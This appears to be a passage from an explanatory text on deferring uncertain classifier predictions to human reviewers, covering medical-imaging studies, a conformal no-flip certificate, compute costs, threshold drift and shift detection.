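Deferring 5% of predictions sends about 56 of the test images to a radiologist. For ResNet-50, the averages imply that roughly 19 of these are errors, a higher share than in the invented example. But about 21 of the network's 40 errors remain among the accepted images.

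Sharma ranked the test images and removed the most uncertain 5%. A clinic sees patients one at a time, so it would have to set an entropy threshold in advance, and the share of deferred patients would then vary. Sharma calls the 5% cut a candidate operating point, not a validated rule. The study doesn't compare this ranking with one based on confidence from a single pass, so the benefit of the other 19 passes is unknown.

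The study shows how hard it can be to keep data separate. Almost half of the images belong to groups of near-duplicates. When an early version of the project split the files at random, accuracy was 98.9%, partly because the network had already seen close copies of test images. Sharma then kept each group within a single split. The files don't identify patients, though, so slices of one person's brain may still be in both the training and test sets. A threshold set on such data could be too permissive for new patients.

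*AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a Dutch study of 41,469 past breast-screening exams from 15,522 women. Verboom and colleagues divided the women into two equal groups, chose thresholds on one group and tested them on the other. The software estimated both the probability of cancer and the uncertainty of that estimate. It decided alone when the uncertainty was low, and two radiologists read the other exams.

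The software could handle 38% of the exams. The strategy would have found 6.6 cancers per 1,000 exams, compared with 6.7 when two radiologists read everything, and recalled 23.6 women per 1,000 instead of 23.9. The AUROC for cancer was 0.96 on the exams where the software was certain and 0.87 on the rest. Younger women with dense breasts were more likely to get an uncertain result, so the time savings would be uneven across patients. The study used old records, and Verboom wants a prospective trial to measure how much reading time the strategy saves.

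### A certificate that the label won't flip

The thresholds above aim to limit errors. Kalita and Singh's no-flip certificate instead limits how often mild changes to an accepted image would alter its label. It uses a method called split-conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from the ranking of values on separate data. For a 5% level, it works as follows:

1. Take 1,000 unlabelled images of the kind the system will meet, and run the network on each image and its six altered copies.
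2. For each image, find the largest change in the logits among the six copies, measured by its length ‖Δ‖, and multiply it by √2. Call the result R.
3. Sort the 1,000 values of R and take the 951st smallest as the threshold q. (The position is 0.95 × 1,001, rounded up.)
4. Run the network once on a new image and certify the image if its logit margin is larger than q.

By the flip inequality, a label can flip only if the margin is at most √2‖Δ‖, so a certified image can flip only if its R is larger than q. If the new image is similar to the other 1,000, its R is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the combined ranking, and 50 of those places are above q. The probability that an image gets a certificate and then flips is therefore at most 50/1,001, just under 5%.

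Kalita and Singh tested the certificate in 84 runs with their pretrained networks.

| Level | Images certified | Certified and flipped | Accuracy, certified | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12.6% | 0.00% | 97.7% | 84.1% |
| 5% | 23.2% | 0.02% | 98.9% | 82.6% |
| 10% | 29.5% | 0.05% | 99.2% | 81.4% |

No run violated the guarantee, and the worst run at the 5% level had a rate of 0.3%. But the 5% is a share of all images, not just the certified ones. With 23.2% of images certified, more than a fifth of the certified labels could have flipped without breaking the guarantee. Fewer than one in a thousand did, which is far better than the theorem guarantees. With convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the certificate covered only 1.2% of the images, so the guarantee would have held even if every certified label had flipped.

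The certificate guarantees stability, not correctness, so a stable but wrong diagnosis of a retinal scan can get a valid certificate. The high accuracy of certified images is easy to explain, since the certificate is a threshold on the logit margin, and predictions with large margins are usually right. (Certified images are oddly least accurate at the strictest level. The averages seem to give every run equal weight, including runs with only a handful of certified images.)

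The guarantee also assumes that new images resemble those used to set q. When Kalita and Singh applied a threshold set on clean CIFAR-10 images to corrupted ones, the certificate covered at most 0.8% of them, which made it nearly useless, but no certified label flipped. If another kind of shift made logit changes larger without shrinking the margins, certified labels could flip more often than the level allows.

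### What it costs to score a prediction

In *ShiftGuard*, a pass through the network takes 0.268 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics card, and computing a combined score adds 0.008 milliseconds. If a person reviews the flagged cases, the review takes far longer than computing even a slow score. Six extra passes for each of 1,000 images would take under two seconds at that speed, while reviewing 230 cases at a minute each takes almost four hours. An extra pass is worth running if it saves any reviews, provided the answer isn't needed immediately.

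The calculation changes when the fallback is a slower model. Suppose the slower model takes as much computation as ten runs of the small network, and the system sends it 23% of the inputs. With MSP, the average input takes the equivalent of 1 + 2.3 = 3.3 runs. With a consistency score that needs seven runs, the average is 7 + 2.3 = 9.3, only slightly less than the ten needed to use the slower model for every input.

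The no-flip certificate avoids most of this computation because it needs the altered copies only when setting the threshold, and one run for each new image.

### When the threshold goes out of date

A fixed threshold can stop meeting its target when the model's error rate rises. If the error rate in the example with 1,000 predictions doubles to 10% and the score still flags the same shares of wrong and correct predictions, 20 of the 740 accepted predictions are wrong. That raises the error rate among accepted predictions from 1.3% to 2.7%. A shift in the data can also change the shares that the score flags.

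Saeed and colleagues measured how often this breaks a guarantee. They used language models to choose among fixed options, such as the topic of a news story, and set thresholds to keep the error rate at or below 10%. The procedure can fail up to 10% of the time, so on similar data we would expect at most about 3 failures in 27 tests. On shifted data, thresholds based on MSP missed the target in 5 to 15 of 27 tests. Thresholds based on a score trained on several uncertainty signals missed it in 3 to 5. This may be partly because the score's training data included two kinds of shifted data, though not the kinds used in the tests.

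*VX-One* (2026), which sorts network traffic to detect intrusions, tried confidence thresholds from 0.05 to 0.99 on types of attack missing from the training data. No single threshold worked across settings. Some overconfident models rejected almost nothing and mostly labelled the unknown attacks as harmless traffic. *VX-One* concludes that such models need recalibration on current data rather than a stricter threshold.

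The system therefore needs to detect shifts. Saeed and colleagues compare the predicted labels in each window of 50 inputs with their usual frequencies. If a model normally predicts two classes 80% and 20% of the time, 50 inputs should give about 40 and 10. Counts of 30 and 20 would give a chi-squared statistic of 10²/40 + 10²/10 = 12.5. By chance, the statistic would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time. This check caught 95% to 99% of the changes in class frequency that monitoring confidence or internal features missed. After an alarm, their system switches to a more cautious threshold, then sets a new one when labelled data from the new conditions arrive.

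Reviewers label only the cases they see, so someone also has to check a random sample of the accepted predictions to estimate how many are wrong. In a sample of 500, a rise in the error rate from 1.3% to 2.7% would increase the expected number of errors from about 6 to 13, which is enough to notice. Random checks also help when the operator didn't build the model, because a model's owner can distort its uncertainty in chosen regions while its accuracy stays high, as Rabanser (2025) shows in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*.
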